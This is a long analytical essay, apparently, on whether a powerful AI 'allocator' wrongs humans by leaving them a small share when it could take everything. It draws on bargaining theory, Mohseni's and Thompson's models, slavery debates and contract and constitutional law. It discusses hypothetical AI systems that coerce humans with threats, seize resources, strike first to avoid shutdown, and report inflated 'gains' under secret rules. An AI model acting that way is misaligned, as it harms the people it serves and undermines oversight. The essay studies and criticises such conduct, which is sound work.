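Humans could reply that the system would not exist without them, so everything it has comes from interacting with them. It isn't clear whether Gauthier's rule requires us to imagine that humans vanished this morning or that they never lived. The second reading seems to prove too much, since people owe their existence to their parents, but we don't normally think that everything they earn comes from interacting with their parents.

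### Can Gauthier get property out of the proviso?

Gauthier hoped to derive property rights from this rule. He imagines several families who share an island. Eve wants part of it for her family alone. If she can be sure of keeping the land, she can live on a small area by farming it intensively, which leaves more for everyone else and gives them someone to trade with. So Eve's claim makes nobody worse off, while anyone who ended it would benefit at other people's expense. Gauthier concludes that she has a right to the land.

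Torek objects that the argument may assume what it needs to prove. If Eve's "exclusive use" means that other people have a *duty* to keep off her land, the argument assumes the right from the start. If it means only that they do keep off, we still need to know whether they may stop. Torek imagines a man called Proudhon who takes some of Eve's crop and fully compensates her for her work and for what she had planned to do with the crop. She is no worse off than she would have been without him, so he hasn't broken the proviso, but he has ignored her claim to decide who may use her land.

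In *Right Constraints?*, Lehning makes the related point that people in Gauthier's theory already have rights when they start bargaining, so those rights can't result from the bargain. Gauthier's main reason for the rule that produces them is that people should not take advantage of each other. Someone who already accepts this has little need for a theory that starts from self-interest, while others can ask why the baseline should be how people would fare in each other's absence rather than at war.

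According to Torek, Gauthier answers that self-interested people have reason to accept the proviso to the extent that they expect to benefit from cooperating with each other, and no further. This makes the proviso useless when humans would need it most, because a system that expected no benefit from cooperating with them would have no reason to accept it. Gauthier would have no more to say to such a system about justice than Hume did.

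So without assuming any rights, Gauthier can exclude only the threats that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out. To exclude the rest, he needs the moral idea that nobody should profit by making others worse off. Humans who complain about the allocator can assert this idea too. They don't have to derive it from the allocator's self-interest, and they probably couldn't.

### Worse than what?

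In *Getting the Baseline Right* (2016), the contractarian Viminitz argues that Gauthier chose the wrong baseline. Both think it would be irrational to comply with a division that makes you worse off, but Gauthier means worse off than if you had never met the other party, while Viminitz means worse off than if you had failed to reach an agreement. Viminitz says the difference between the two is often "a matter of life and death".

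Suppose an AI system offers humans 30 of 100 units and will take everything if they refuse. By Gauthier's baseline, they would lose 70 units, so it would be irrational to accept. If they refuse for that reason, they end up with nothing. By Viminitz's baseline, they would gain 30 units and should accept.

Viminitz's view seems right as advice to people in that position. A defender of Gauthier could reply that people known for refusing unfair terms will receive fewer threats. That is true of threats made only to extract a payment, but a reputation for refusing won't deter a system that would readily take everything.

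Advice can be good for the weaker side without defending the stronger one, as with the kidnapper and the parents. Contractarians use a single baseline to decide both what it is rational to accept and what people owe each other. If we separate these questions, Viminitz can be right about the first while the no-interaction baseline remains relevant to the second.

### How a threat changes the terms

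The mathematician John Nash worked out how two rational bargainers would divide the gains from an agreement. In his solution of 1950, each side has a disagreement point, written d, which is what it would get if bargaining failed. Nash laid down a few conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. For example, there should be no other agreement that both sides would prefer, and two sides in identical positions should get the same. He proved that only one rule meets them all, which is to choose the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

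(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs that the two sides get from the agreement.

Suppose humans and an AI system can produce 100 units together or 40 each separately, and each side's payoff is the number of units it gets. If humans get h units, the product of the two sides' gains over working separately is (h − 40) × (60 − h), which is largest when h is 50. Each side then gets its 40 units plus half of the extra 20.

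In 1953 Nash let the bargainers choose their disagreement points. Each side first commits itself to a threat, which it must carry out if they fail to agree. Suppose the AI system can threaten an attack that would leave humans with nothing and use up 10 of the system's own units, leaving it with 30 instead of 40. Humans have no threat of their own. The product is now h × (70 − h), which is largest when h is 35, so the system gets 65.

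The system never attacks, because the threat is enough. Humans are 35 units better off than if bargaining had failed, and 5 units worse off than if the system had left them alone. The attack would hurt the system too, but a threat improves one side's terms as long as carrying it out would hurt the other side more. Here humans would lose 40 units and the system 10, so the system's share rises by half the difference, or 15.

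Economists often add a number for bargaining power, to cover advantages such as patience or the ability to move first. If p is the system's power (between 0 and 1), the product becomes

(u_H − d_H)^(1 − p) × (u_A − d_A)^p,

with H for humans and A for the AI system. With p at 0.8, humans get only a fifth of the 70 units that peace saves, which is 14. As p approaches 1, they get barely more than their disagreement point.

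We can accept all this as a prediction without thinking the outcome is fair. The mathematics does not require the disagreement point to be what people had before they met.

### A share that is both a gain and a loss

Mohseni uses this gap to test the hope that humans and AI systems will keep benefiting each other because each needs the other. In the model, a relationship counts as mutually beneficial only if each side does better than it would without the other. But bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which may be lower. The world before AI is the comparison people have in mind when they hope humans will be better off because of AI. Mohseni doesn't say it is the right moral standard, and notes that a standard of fair division might lead to different verdicts.

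For the calculations, Mohseni writes the human payoff as

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx),

where x is humans' share of all resources and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. The formula builds in diminishing returns, since the payoff rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. Before AI, humans have everything (x = 1) and productivity is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632.

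Suppose that AI makes resources 100 times as productive. Humans then need a share of only 1 percent to be as well off as before, because 100 × 0.01 = 1. Suppose also that humans would lose 90 percent of their old payoff if bargaining failed, leaving them with a payoff of about 0.063. A share of about 0.065 percent would give them that same reduced payoff, so they would prefer any larger share to a breakdown.

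This fits the earlier example in which humans held 100 units before the system raised the total to 10,000, since 100 units are 1 percent of the new total:

| Human share | Units | Payoff | Compared with before AI | Compared with failed bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.010 | −0.622 | −0.053 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.095 | −0.537 | +0.032 |
| 0.3% | 30 | 0.259 | −0.373 | +0.196 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.632 | 0 | +0.569 |
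| 2% | 200 | 0.865 | +0.233 | +0.801 |

Every share between 0.065 percent and 1 percent is a gain by one measure and a loss by the other. An allocator that left humans 30 units could truthfully report that they had gained about 0.2, even though their payoff would be less than half what it was before AI.

The range grows with the damage the system could do. If humans would lose half of their old payoff when bargaining failed, they would need about 0.38 percent to prefer an agreement. If they would lose 99 percent, they would need about 0.006 percent, and if they would lose everything, any share would be enough. This last case is the allocator's original argument, with total seizure as the baseline. If gains are measured from the disagreement point, a system can make the same 30 units look more generous by building better weapons.

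A tiny share is enough only with enormous growth. In this example, Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01 percent would leave humans worse off than a breakdown in bargaining, and it would restore their old payoff only if productivity rose 10,000-fold. The formula treats well-being as a matter of resources, so the result doesn't cover people who also want a say in how the world develops.

### What makes a selfish system leave humans enough

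In Mohseni's model, an AI system that does not care about humans will leave them as well off as before only if it needs them or they could harm it.

Suppose first that the system benefits from human cooperation. If it could produce 95 percent as much alone, that cooperation accounts for 5 percent of its output, and it would give up at most 5 percent of resources to keep it. Humans in our example need 1 percent, so a deal that benefits both is possible. If the system could produce 99.5 percent as much alone, it would give up at most half a percent, and no such deal exists. The system's overall capability doesn't change these limits, because greater capability multiplies what it gets with and without humans by the same factor.

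Even a system that could produce nothing without humans might leave them badly off. Suppose people need 0.3 percent of resources to keep working, and the system has all the bargaining power. It will give them exactly 0.3 percent. They prefer this to a breakdown in bargaining, but they are still far worse off than they were before AI.

Fear works in much the same way. If humans could destroy 2 percent of the system's output, it would give up as much as 2 percent of resources to prevent this. If its output then grew tenfold but humans could do no more damage than before, the same attack would destroy only 0.2 percent. Peace that rests on fear alone is also not mutually beneficial in Mohseni's sense, because the system would do better without humans.

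A system that neither needs, fears nor cares about humans has no reason to leave them anything. Every unit they keep is a unit it can't use, so it would not prefer any deal to a breakdown in bargaining. Humans then get only what they can hold on to after the breakdown, which is a tenth of their old payoff in the example and nothing if the system would take everything. So in the model, a system of this kind never leaves humans 30 units as part of a deal. If a real system did, at least one of the three assumptions about it must be wrong.

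Mohseni accepts that such a system might leave humans alone if it could get all it wanted elsewhere. Humans would then lose nothing if bargaining failed. But a system with insatiable goals would want their resources too, and it could get them without fighting, by outbidding people for land and energy. People would then lose much of what they had without anyone breaking a law.

The remaining possibility is that the system cares about humans. Suppose it gives weight α to the human payoff and 1 − α to its own goal, and that each percent of resources is worth 1 point to its goal. Humans need 1 percent, which gives them a payoff of 0.632. For the system to prefer leaving humans that 1 percent over taking everything, α × 0.632 must be greater than (1 − α) × 1, so α must be above about 0.61. If the system becomes 100 times as capable, the same percent is worth 100 points to its goal and α must exceed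 0.99. But if human productivity also rises 100-fold, humans need only a hundredth as much and the requirement falls back to 0.61. As Mohseni warns, these figures depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs. In general, a system with an endless use for resources has to care more about humans as it becomes more capable, unless humans' needs shrink just as fast.

### Which humans have the power, and when

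The argument so far has treated humans as a single bargaining party. Suppose instead that an AI system needs technicians and that several countries can supply equally good ones. The countries will undercut one another until none gets more than its disagreement payoff, however badly the system needs them. Mohseni concludes that an AI system's dependence on people protects them only if it can't get what they supply from anyone else.

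In one of the model's computed examples, 5 percent of people control the chips that the system relies on. They stay better off than before AI until the system is almost entirely independent, even if it cares nothing for them. Well before that point, everyone else stays better off only if the system cares a great deal about them, partly because Mohseni assumes that they have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. A system that dealt only with the chip owners could claim that "humans" had accepted its terms and gained from them, even though most people had neither accepted the terms nor gained.

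Bargaining power also changes with time. If humans expect a system to become much stronger, they may doubt that it will keep to today's terms and so stop its development while they still can. Both sides might have done better if the system could have bound itself to leave humans a decent share. Mohseni therefore recommends making such commitments early, since later terms would reflect the system's greater power. If humans wait, their disagreement point falls every year, and the same 30 units count as a larger "gain", even though humans receive no more than before.

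### When taking everything doesn't pay

Thompson is more optimistic than Mohseni about what a selfish superintelligence would do. One of his reasons, as we saw, is that a patient system does better by taxing productive people than by ruining them. He also considers a system that is too strong to punish and can take from humans only once, so it has no future tax revenue to protect.

Humans in this case can decline to produce more than they need to survive. The system may want zinc, but it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. It can pay in advance, or it can ignore humans and look elsewhere. Write E for the value of the zinc it would get by trading, I for what it gets by ignoring humans, and β for how much it values a unit later relative to a unit now. It pays in advance if

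β ≥ I / E.

If the zinc is worth 100 to the AI system and ignoring humans is worth 60, the system will pay humans to mine it as long as β is at least 0.6. If humans took the money and mined nothing, the system would seize what little they had, so they do better to keep their promise.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the system, they can't escape to a rival, and the system is impatient. But the power to withhold future work protects only things that don't exist yet. The ore already exists, and a system with its own mining robots could take the land that contains it.

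Thompson and Mohseni disagree less than they seem to, because they measure success differently. Thompson asks when a system would stop short of taking everything, and Mohseni asks when it would leave humans as well off as before. A system that taxes away 70 units and leaves 30 meets Thompson's standard but not Mohseni's. Thompson says that humans do worse as he makes the system stronger. He also accepts that his reasoning covers enslavement, since a patient owner would give enslaved people food, healthcare and education whenever this let him extract more from them. They would be better off than if he had worked them to death, but if that made their treatment a gain, Gauthier's masters could have defended themselves in the same way.

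### Trade between humans and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, to make peace more attractive to both sides. They focus on systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. Under present law such a system is its owner's property, and the owner has good reason to shut it down or reprogram it. The system therefore has a reason to strike first, which gives humans another reason to shut it down. A single treaty not to destroy each other would do little to change this, since the victim of a breach would not be around to sue. But billions of small deals would make each side valuable to the other.

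They illustrate the losses from conflict with a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than 40. That 40 percent is also a disagreement point. If humans held 70 percent to begin with, a treaty that left them 45 would be better for them than the war but would still leave them with over a third less than they had. If the system were 99 percent sure of winning a war that destroyed only 1 percent, humans could expect just under 1 percent from fighting, and the two sides would save very little by avoiding it.

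Trade therefore has to provide most of the incentive when one side is much stronger. Salib and Goldstein argue that it could, even if AI systems became better than humans at every task. They describe a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in billings. Betty takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her. In the same way, an AI system might pay people to look after its computers because it had better uses for its own time.

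Salib and Goldstein say that whether this works depends on which resource the system is short of. Suppose a repair takes the system one hour on a chip and 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while a person who does it needs 20 kilowatt-hours' worth of food and heating. The system will hire the person if it is short of chips but has plenty of electricity. If it is short of electricity, it will do the repair itself, and would gain more from the other 18 kilowatt-hours than from the person's work. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They also set aside systems so powerful that they could defeat humanity with almost no losses and would gain almost nothing from trade.

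Mohseni's model adds a stricter condition than humans being worth hiring for something. What they add has to be worth more than the share they need to be as well off as before, and they must not undercut one another. If these conditions hold, humans might become very rich, and an allocator that traded with them could measure their gain against what they had before AI. Otherwise, humans might still have jobs but be poorer than before.

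Humans could also sell their land and minerals, which an AI system might want even if it had no use for human labor. As Salib and Goldstein note, this gives the system a reason for peace only until the sale is complete. After that, people with nothing else to offer would have to live on what the system had promised them, and would need someone to make it pay. Mohseni points out that if humans no longer had any power over the system, enforcement would have to come from another AI system, whose own concern for humans would then matter, or from a constraint inside the first system.

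## How have political thought and law treated people who cite a danger they created?

People who held others at their mercy used the allocator's argument long before AI systems existed. Roman lawyers reasoned that an army could kill the enemies it captured, so it did them a favour by enslaving them. The Roman jurist Pomponius derived *servus*, the Latin word for a slave, from a verb meaning "to save". In a 1786 essay against the slave trade, Thomas Clarkson writes that victors claimed a right to hold back their swords and "commute blood for service".

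### The spared captive

Two seventeenth-century writers still defended the argument. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius held that a captive could give up his liberty in exchange for his life. Hobbes thought captives should pay the ransoms they promised, and that they also owed obedience if they had promised it in return for their lives.

John Locke gave a narrower version in *Of Slavery*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He denied that anyone could become a slave by agreement, because people have no right to take their own lives and can't give someone else a power they lack. But he thought a man who has done something that deserves death has forfeited his life. Whoever has the right to kill him may delay killing him and make him work instead, and "does him no injury by it". Locke added that if the man finds slavery worse than death, he can resist his master and get himself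 killed.

By "injury" Locke meant a wrong, so he is claiming more than that the slave is no worse off. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The captor has a right to kill the captive.
2. Slavery is no worse for the captive than death, since he can still choose death.
3. If you have a right to do something to a person, you don't wrong him by doing something else that is no worse for him.
4. So the captor doesn't wrong the captive by enslaving him.

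This is very close to the argument that an allocator may leave humans 30 units because it could permissibly have taken everything. But Locke gives the allocator little support, because he grants the captor a right to kill only because of what the captive did, and most people have done nothing that would forfeit their lives or property.

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu rejected the argument that captors may enslave prisoners because they had the right to kill them. He remarked that one would never have expected slavery to come from pity. He argued that killing in war is lawful only when absolutely necessary, and that a captor who enslaves a man can't claim he had to kill him, because sparing him showed that he didn't have to.

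Montesquieu adds that war gives captors no right over prisoners except to stop them from doing further harm. A slave-owner who says he would otherwise have had to kill the man he enslaved could therefore justify locking him up for a while, but not making him work for the rest of his life. Similarly, an allocator that said humans were too dangerous to leave alone might have a reason to take their weapons, but it would still have to explain why it took their farms.

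Montesquieu's point about necessity doesn't apply to someone who claims a right to punish, as Locke's captor does. Montesquieu answers that claim separately, arguing that a murderer can't object to the law that condemns him because it has protected him all his life, whereas the law of slavery has never done anything for the slave. Clarkson reports that Grotius and others also defended slavery as punishment and reparation, though he says the ancients had claimed only a right of capture.

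Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *Slavery*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), also denied that a captor has the right to kill his prisoners. He thought wars were fought between states, so soldiers were enemies only while they were fighting. Once they surrender, they are ordinary people again and nobody may kill them. A captor who spares a prisoner in exchange for his freedom therefore had no right to take his life in the first place. Rousseau also found the argument circular. If a captor may kill an enemy only when he can't enslave him, he can't derive the right to enslave him from the right to kill him.

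Rousseau then granted, for the sake of argument, that the victor had a right to kill, but denied that this would give him any authority over the captive. A victor who takes the captive's liberty instead of his life "has killed him usefully", and the two are still at war. The captive has to obey only while he is forced to. Hobbes had said the same of captives kept in chains, but not of those who had promised obedience. If Rousseau is right, humans who accepted 30 units to avoid losing everything would owe the allocator nothing in return, and could take back the other 70 if they got the chance.

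Some masters defended slavery by pointing out that they fed their slaves. Montesquieu replied that slavery should then be limited to people who can't earn a living, and asked who would want slaves like that. An allocator that feeds people from the farms it took from them could expect a similar reply. Montesquieu and Rousseau also thought that the argument for enslaving captives failed for the captives' children, who had never fought anyone. Rousseau said that parents can't give away their children's liberty, so a government with unlimited power would need the consent of every new generation. Even if everyone alive agreed to the allocator's 30 units, people born afterward would not have agreed.

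### Getting drunk before the crime

Criminal courts hear a similar argument when a defendant relies on an excuse he created. In *Attorney-General for Northern Ireland v Gallagher* (1961), a man who had decided to kill his wife bought a knife and a bottle of whisky, drank from the bottle, and killed her. Lord Denning said in the House of Lords that someone who forms the intention to kill while sane and sober, and then drinks to give himself courage, can't use his drunkenness as a defence. Lawyers call this *actio libera in causa*, an act free in its cause, because the defendant was in control when he started drinking, even if he was not fully in control when he killed.

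Defendants can lose a defence even if they didn't plan the danger they cite. Duress is a defence to many crimes, but in *R v Hasan* (2005) the House of Lords refused it to people who choose to associate with criminals when they foresee, or should foresee, that those criminals might coerce them with threats of violence. An AI system that joined a race for resources and then said its rivals had forced it to seize human farms would be making the same excuse.

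Refusing the defence is sometimes unwise, however. Suppose a man hates his neighbour and starts a forest fire, knowing that the town can then be saved only by burning the neighbour's field as a firebreak. Once the fire is spreading, he should burn the field. If burning it were a crime, he would have a reason to let the town burn. The American law professor Paul Robinson proposed in 1985 that courts should accept the defence for the later act and punish the earlier one, in this case starting the fire in order to destroy the field.

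This seems to me a good way to treat an allocator that has made itself dangerous. We want it to leave 30 units rather than none, just as we want the man to burn the field, and we can say so without excusing how it became dangerous. It also deals with an awkward feature of the allocator's argument, which starts when only bad options are left.

Provoked self-defence is more difficult. In *What Should We Say about Contrived 'Self-Defense' Defenses?*, Farrell imagines a man who wants to hurt a woman and get away with it. He insults her mildly, knowing she will lose her temper and attack him, and then injures her while defending himself. Farrell, a philosopher, asks what would be morally right rather than what courts should do.

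Farrell starts from the principle that if someone knowingly and wrongfully creates a situation in which either he or another person must be harmed, the other person may, within reason, choose that the wrongdoer be harmed. In his example, a helicopter pilot comes to collect five climbers from a mountain. They paid for a large helicopter in case of storms, but he has brought a small one to save money. A storm arrives, and the helicopter can safely carry only five of the six people. The pilot suggests that the climbers draw lots to see which of them will spend the night on the rocks. But one of the climbers can fly a helicopter, so Farrell thinks it is fair to leave the pilot behind.

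The pilot's suggestion resembles an allocator's offer to divide what is left after it has created a shortage. Suppose humans need 60 units to live decently and the allocator needs 60 to keep running. There would have been enough for both, but the allocator wasted resources on a reckless project and only 100 units remain. By Farrell's principle, the allocator should manage with 40, and it can't propose an equal split as though the shortage were bad luck.

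The insulted woman could have walked away, so Farrell holds her partly responsible for the fight and lets the man defend himself. But because the man set up the fight, he must take great care to do no more harm than he has to, and he should probably pay for at least part of her recovery. If she'd had no control over her reaction, and he had counted on that, he would have no right to defend himself. American law can be harsher than Farrell. The Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, doesn't let someone use deadly force if they provoked the attack in order to kill or seriously injure the attacker.

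So an allocator that goaded people into sabotaging its power stations might still be allowed to guard them, but not to seize 70 units for security when better fences would have been enough.

### Breaking a contract for reasons of one's own

In English law, a contract ends if a later event makes it impossible to perform or turns it into something radically different from what the parties agreed. Lawyers call this frustration. A party can't claim frustration because of an event it caused.

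The leading case is *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935). A Canadian company had hired a trawler and needed a government licence to fish with it. The company applied for licences for all five trawlers it was operating and received three. It gave them to other boats, then claimed that the hire contract had ended because it couldn't legally fish with the hired trawler. The company hadn't caused the shortage of licences, but the Privy Council, then Canada's final court of appeal, made it keep paying because it had chosen which boats would go without. An allocator might also face a real shortage and still be responsible for deciding that humans would go short.

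More often, a party uses a future breach to get better terms. Elhauge (2015), in *Contrived Threats v. Uncontrived Warnings*, offers a test for when this is coercive. A threat to do something otherwise lawful is *contrived* if the threatener wouldn't have done it if threats were impossible. Under this test, courts should refuse to enforce a deal that results from a contrived threat, at least if carrying out the threat would have left the victim significantly worse off. If the threatener would have done it anyway, the statement is an uncontrived warning, and both sides gain from the chance to avoid the threatened act.

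That seems to favor an allocator that really would have taken everything, but Elhauge also considers people who arrange for their threats to become true. Suppose a supplier has agreed to deliver goods for $100. The goods cost $90 to make, and the supplier would owe $15 in damages if it broke the contract.

| | Cost of making the goods | Result of delivering at $100 | Result of breaking the contract |
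|---|---|---|---|
| Before it scraps a machine | $90 | gain of $10 | loss of $15 |
| After it scraps the machine | $120 | loss of $20 | loss of $15 |

After scrapping the machine, the supplier would rather break the contract than deliver. A buyer who urgently needs the goods might then agree to pay $140, raising the supplier's profit from $10 to $20. Elhauge counts the threat as contrived, although it is completely believable, because the supplier had no reason to scrap the machine except to demand more money. He quotes an American appeals court in *T & S Brass & Bronze Works v. Pic-Air* (1986), which said that a legitimate reason for demanding new terms must be outside the control of the party demanding them.

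The economist Thomas Schelling defined warnings by the speaker's interests just before speaking. By then the supplier's machine is already gone, so on his definition the supplier is only giving a warning. Elhauge gets a different answer because he looks further back. His example is a loan shark who cultivates a vicious character because it helps him collect debts, and who ends up killing people even when nobody will hear about it. An allocator that made itself greedy to improve its bargaining position would be like the loan shark. If it was greedy for some other reason, its claim that it would otherwise have taken everything could pass the test.

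In contract cases, courts do accept some claims about what would otherwise have happened, even when the party making the claim would have caused it. A seller whose costs have risen by 17 percent, or who has had a better offer from someone else, may be able to renegotiate, and Elhauge thinks courts are right to enforce the new price if the seller would otherwise have broken the contract. A seller with a better offer would break the contract by choice, to make more money, and the law lets the seller give that as a reason to renegotiate.

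I think courts can be lenient about a seller's threat to walk away because the buyer could claim damages if the seller did. Humans would have no such claim to fall back on when negotiating with an AI system that answered to no court, since it could take everything without paying damages.

Elhauge also argues against adding a moral baseline, as Nozick did for the slave-owner. If someone will otherwise do something immoral, forbidding a deal that would prevent it only guarantees that it happens. This point is serious and may be a reason to let humans make binding agreements with a system that would otherwise ruin them. But it concerns which agreements to enforce and doesn't show that the system is behaving well. Elhauge says that when the law punishes conduct too lightly, the proper remedy is a bigger penalty. He also sets aside threats to do something independently illegal, which courts can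 condemn without his test. A threat to seize everything humans own would presumably be of that kind.

### Unlawful detention that could have been lawful

Sometimes a wrongdoer could have reached the same result lawfully. The UK Constitutional Law Association's *Lumba v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011) describes such a case. The British government was detaining foreign nationals after their prison sentences ended, while it prepared to deport them. Officials were following an unpublished policy on whom to detain, which contradicted the published one. Two detainees, Walumba Lumba and Kadian Mighty, sued for false imprisonment. The government could have detained them lawfully under the published policy.

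The UK Supreme Court (2011) held by six judges to three that the government had falsely imprisoned both men, and also by six to three that they should get £1 each in damages. Only Lords Dyson, Collins and Kerr were in both majorities. Three judges thought that detention which would have happened anyway was not false imprisonment, and three others thought that £1 was too little.

The court used different baselines to decide whether the government had wronged the men and how much they had lost. On the first question, it asked whether the government had lawful authority for what it actually did. Law Gazette's *Damages* reports that applying a causation test here was a mistake, and that the government had to prove its justification. On the second question, the court compared what happened with what would have happened if the government had used its power properly. The men would have been in the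 same cells for the same time, so they had lost nothing that money could make up for.

Later that year the UK Supreme Court took the same approach in Kambadzi's case. Officials had not reviewed his detention as often as their policy required, so it was unlawful for the periods without a review. But he would get only nominal damages if a proper review would have kept him in detention.

This is the distinction between wronging and harming, with a court order attached. For the allocator, it means that "you would have lost it anyway" could at most reduce the bill. Even that depends on what the alternative was. According to the law report summarised by the Inner Temple Library (2011), the men got nominal damages because they "could and would" have been detained if the government had acted lawfully. An allocator would have to show both. Here is how the same reasoning might apply if it wrongly took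 70 of the humans' 100 units:

| What it would otherwise have done | Could it lawfully have done that? | What humans lost |
|---|---|---|
| Left humans alone | yes | 70 units |
| Taken all 100 for its own projects | no | 70 units |
| Diverted a flood to save a city, destroying all 100 | yes | nothing |

The middle row goes beyond what the judges had to decide, since Lumba would otherwise have been detained lawfully. But it would be very odd to reduce the damages a kidnapper owes because he would otherwise have kidnapped the same person in some other way, or kept them for longer.

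An award of £1 is unsatisfying, partly because a government that expects to pay so little may be tempted to keep its policies secret. The comparison also leaves out the men's lost chance to object meaningfully. The court said that people need to know enough about a policy to make meaningful objections before officials decide their case, and these men had been arguing against a policy that nobody was using. Humans who discovered that an allocator had settled their share by a secret rule would have a similar complaint, even if an open process would have given them the same 30 units.

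### May a government attach any terms to a benefit it could withdraw?

For over a century, American courts have disagreed about whether a government can justify the conditions it puts on a benefit by saying that the recipient would otherwise have had nothing. A government usually doesn't have to provide grants, jobs or tax breaks, so some judges have concluded that it may attach any conditions it likes. They reason that the greater power to refuse a benefit includes the lesser power to offer it on terms. Others say that a government can't use a benefit to make people give up their constitutional rights. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine* gives the example of a city that doesn't owe anyone a job as a police officer, but still can't hire an officer on the condition that they stop criticising the mayor's politics in off-duty speeches.

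*Frost v. Railroad Commission* (1926) concerned a California rule that let truckers use the highways only if they became common carriers, which must serve any customer who pays. California could have banned the truckers from its highways altogether, but at the time they had a constitutional right not to be ordered to become common carriers, and the Supreme Court struck down the condition. Critics objected that the truckers were better off as common carriers than with no access to the roads.

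Elhauge replies that California was never going to ban trucking, because the state's economy depended on it. If California hadn't been able to attach the condition, it would have let the truckers drive unconditionally. So the power to attach conditions wasn't a lesser power than the power to ban trucking, since it let California get something it couldn't have got through a ban. The critics had confused what California *could* have done with what it *would* have done, and an allocator makes the same mistake when it calls 30 units a gain merely because it was strong enough to take everything.

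Kreimer's *Allocational Sanctions* (1984) used history, equality and prediction as baselines to tell a penalty from an offer. For example, a city might give each of its theatres $10,000 a year and tell one that it will lose the money if it keeps staging plays that mock the mayor.

- **History:** the theatre had the grant last year, so losing it is a penalty.
- **Equality:** theatres that don't mock the mayor keep their grants, so this one is worse off than others like it.
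- **Prediction:** if the city weren't allowed to attach the condition, it would probably go on funding all the theatres, so again this is a penalty.

No single baseline is enough. Under history alone, a government could never end a benefit, yet it could attach any condition to a new one. Under equality alone, the city could comply by cutting off every theatre. Kreimer worried that a government can manipulate the prediction baseline, though it looks the most sensible of the three. For example, the mayor could announce that the city will abolish theatre grants unless it can choose the plays. If people believe this, a theatre that gives in appears to gain $10,000.

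An allocator can manipulate predictions in the same way, by saying often enough that it would otherwise take everything, or by starting to take it. The historical baseline is useful here because the allocator can't change it. Humans had 100 units, whatever the allocator now says it would have done next. Equality is a useful standard if the allocator gives 30 units to people who praise it and none to its critics, but it is less useful if everyone gets the same poor share.

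Elhauge prefers prediction alone as the baseline and thinks the other baselines make the results worse. His main example is *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress wanted the states to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. It threatened to withhold both the new funds and existing Medicaid money from states that refused. The existing money was worth more than 10 percent of the average state's budget. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress could withhold only the new funds.

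According to Elhauge, Congress liked an expanded Medicaid best, the existing programme second and no Medicaid least. On that ranking, Congress would have kept the existing programme if it couldn't threaten the states, so the threat was contrived. The ruling provided a rough test of this prediction, because Congress could no longer use the threat and made no move to abolish Medicaid. Humans will rarely get such good evidence about an allocator, because they would have to take away its power to bargain over their share and then see whether it seized everything.

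Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that Congress could have avoided the problem by first repealing Medicaid, which would have left the states with nothing, and then offering a larger version on new terms. Elhauge answers that the repeal would have been part of the threat, unless Congress would have repealed Medicaid even with no prospect of getting the states to agree. So a prediction has to start before the government began preparing its offer, just as in the supplier's case it has to start before the supplier scrapped the machine.

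I'm less comfortable with what Elhauge says about a more hostile Congress. He thinks that if Congress had truly preferred no Medicaid to the existing programme, the same demand would have been an honest warning, and constitutional. The states would then welcome the chance to accept, and he is probably right that this would be best for them. But on this view, the less a government cares about poor patients, the more it can demand for continuing to treat them, much as the counterfactual account of harm gives malevolent people an advantage. Elhauge could add that a government which adopted this hostility for leverage would be making a contrived threat, although courts would have trouble proving it.

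Predictions may be easier to manipulate when one person makes the decision. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes the law professor Mitchell Berman on how President Trump's administration withdrew billions of dollars from universities that wouldn't fully dismantle their diversity programmes, and threatened to cut off funds for Maine's public schools because the state let some transgender athletes compete in girls' sports. Huberfeld and Lawrence (2026) argue that courts should distinguish conditions set by Congress, or under powers it has formally delegated, from those that officials create by other means, such as choosing when to enforce a law. I think one reason to do so is that a president can carry out a threat the day he makes it, and an AI system could act even faster, whereas Congress can't abolish a programme until hundreds of legislators have voted.

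Some conditions on a government benefit are acceptable even though the government itself would choose to withhold the benefit without them. In *Steward Machine Co. v. Davis* (1937), Congress taxed employers to pay for unemployment insurance and gave a tax credit to those who paid into a state scheme. A company that had paid the tax argued that Congress was coercing the states into setting up schemes. The Supreme Court disagreed. Elhauge explains that Congress would have given no credit at all if it couldn't have attached the condition. Congress didn't owe anyone the credit. This resembles the allocator that finds resources around distant stars and gives humans some of them with conditions, assuming that it was entitled to keep them all. Simons, writing in the *San Diego Law Review*, similarly defends a narrow version of the argument that the greater power includes the lesser.

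A government can also attach a condition to a benefit if it could have imposed the same requirement directly. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold research grants from universities whose law schools refused to host military recruiters. So if an AI system had legitimate authority to stop people from sabotaging a hospital's power supply, it could make part of their share depend on leaving the hospital alone. That authority would have to come from something other than the AI's ability to take everything.

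## Do people judge an allocation by what the allocator could have taken?

Judges and philosophers argue about which baseline people should use. To find out which baselines people actually use, economists have run experiments that change the options an allocator had but didn't take.

Most of these experiments use one of two games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, one player decides the split and the other can't reject it. An allocator is more like a dictator if it has overwhelming power, and more like a proposer if it still needs humans to cooperate.

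### The same offer next to different alternatives

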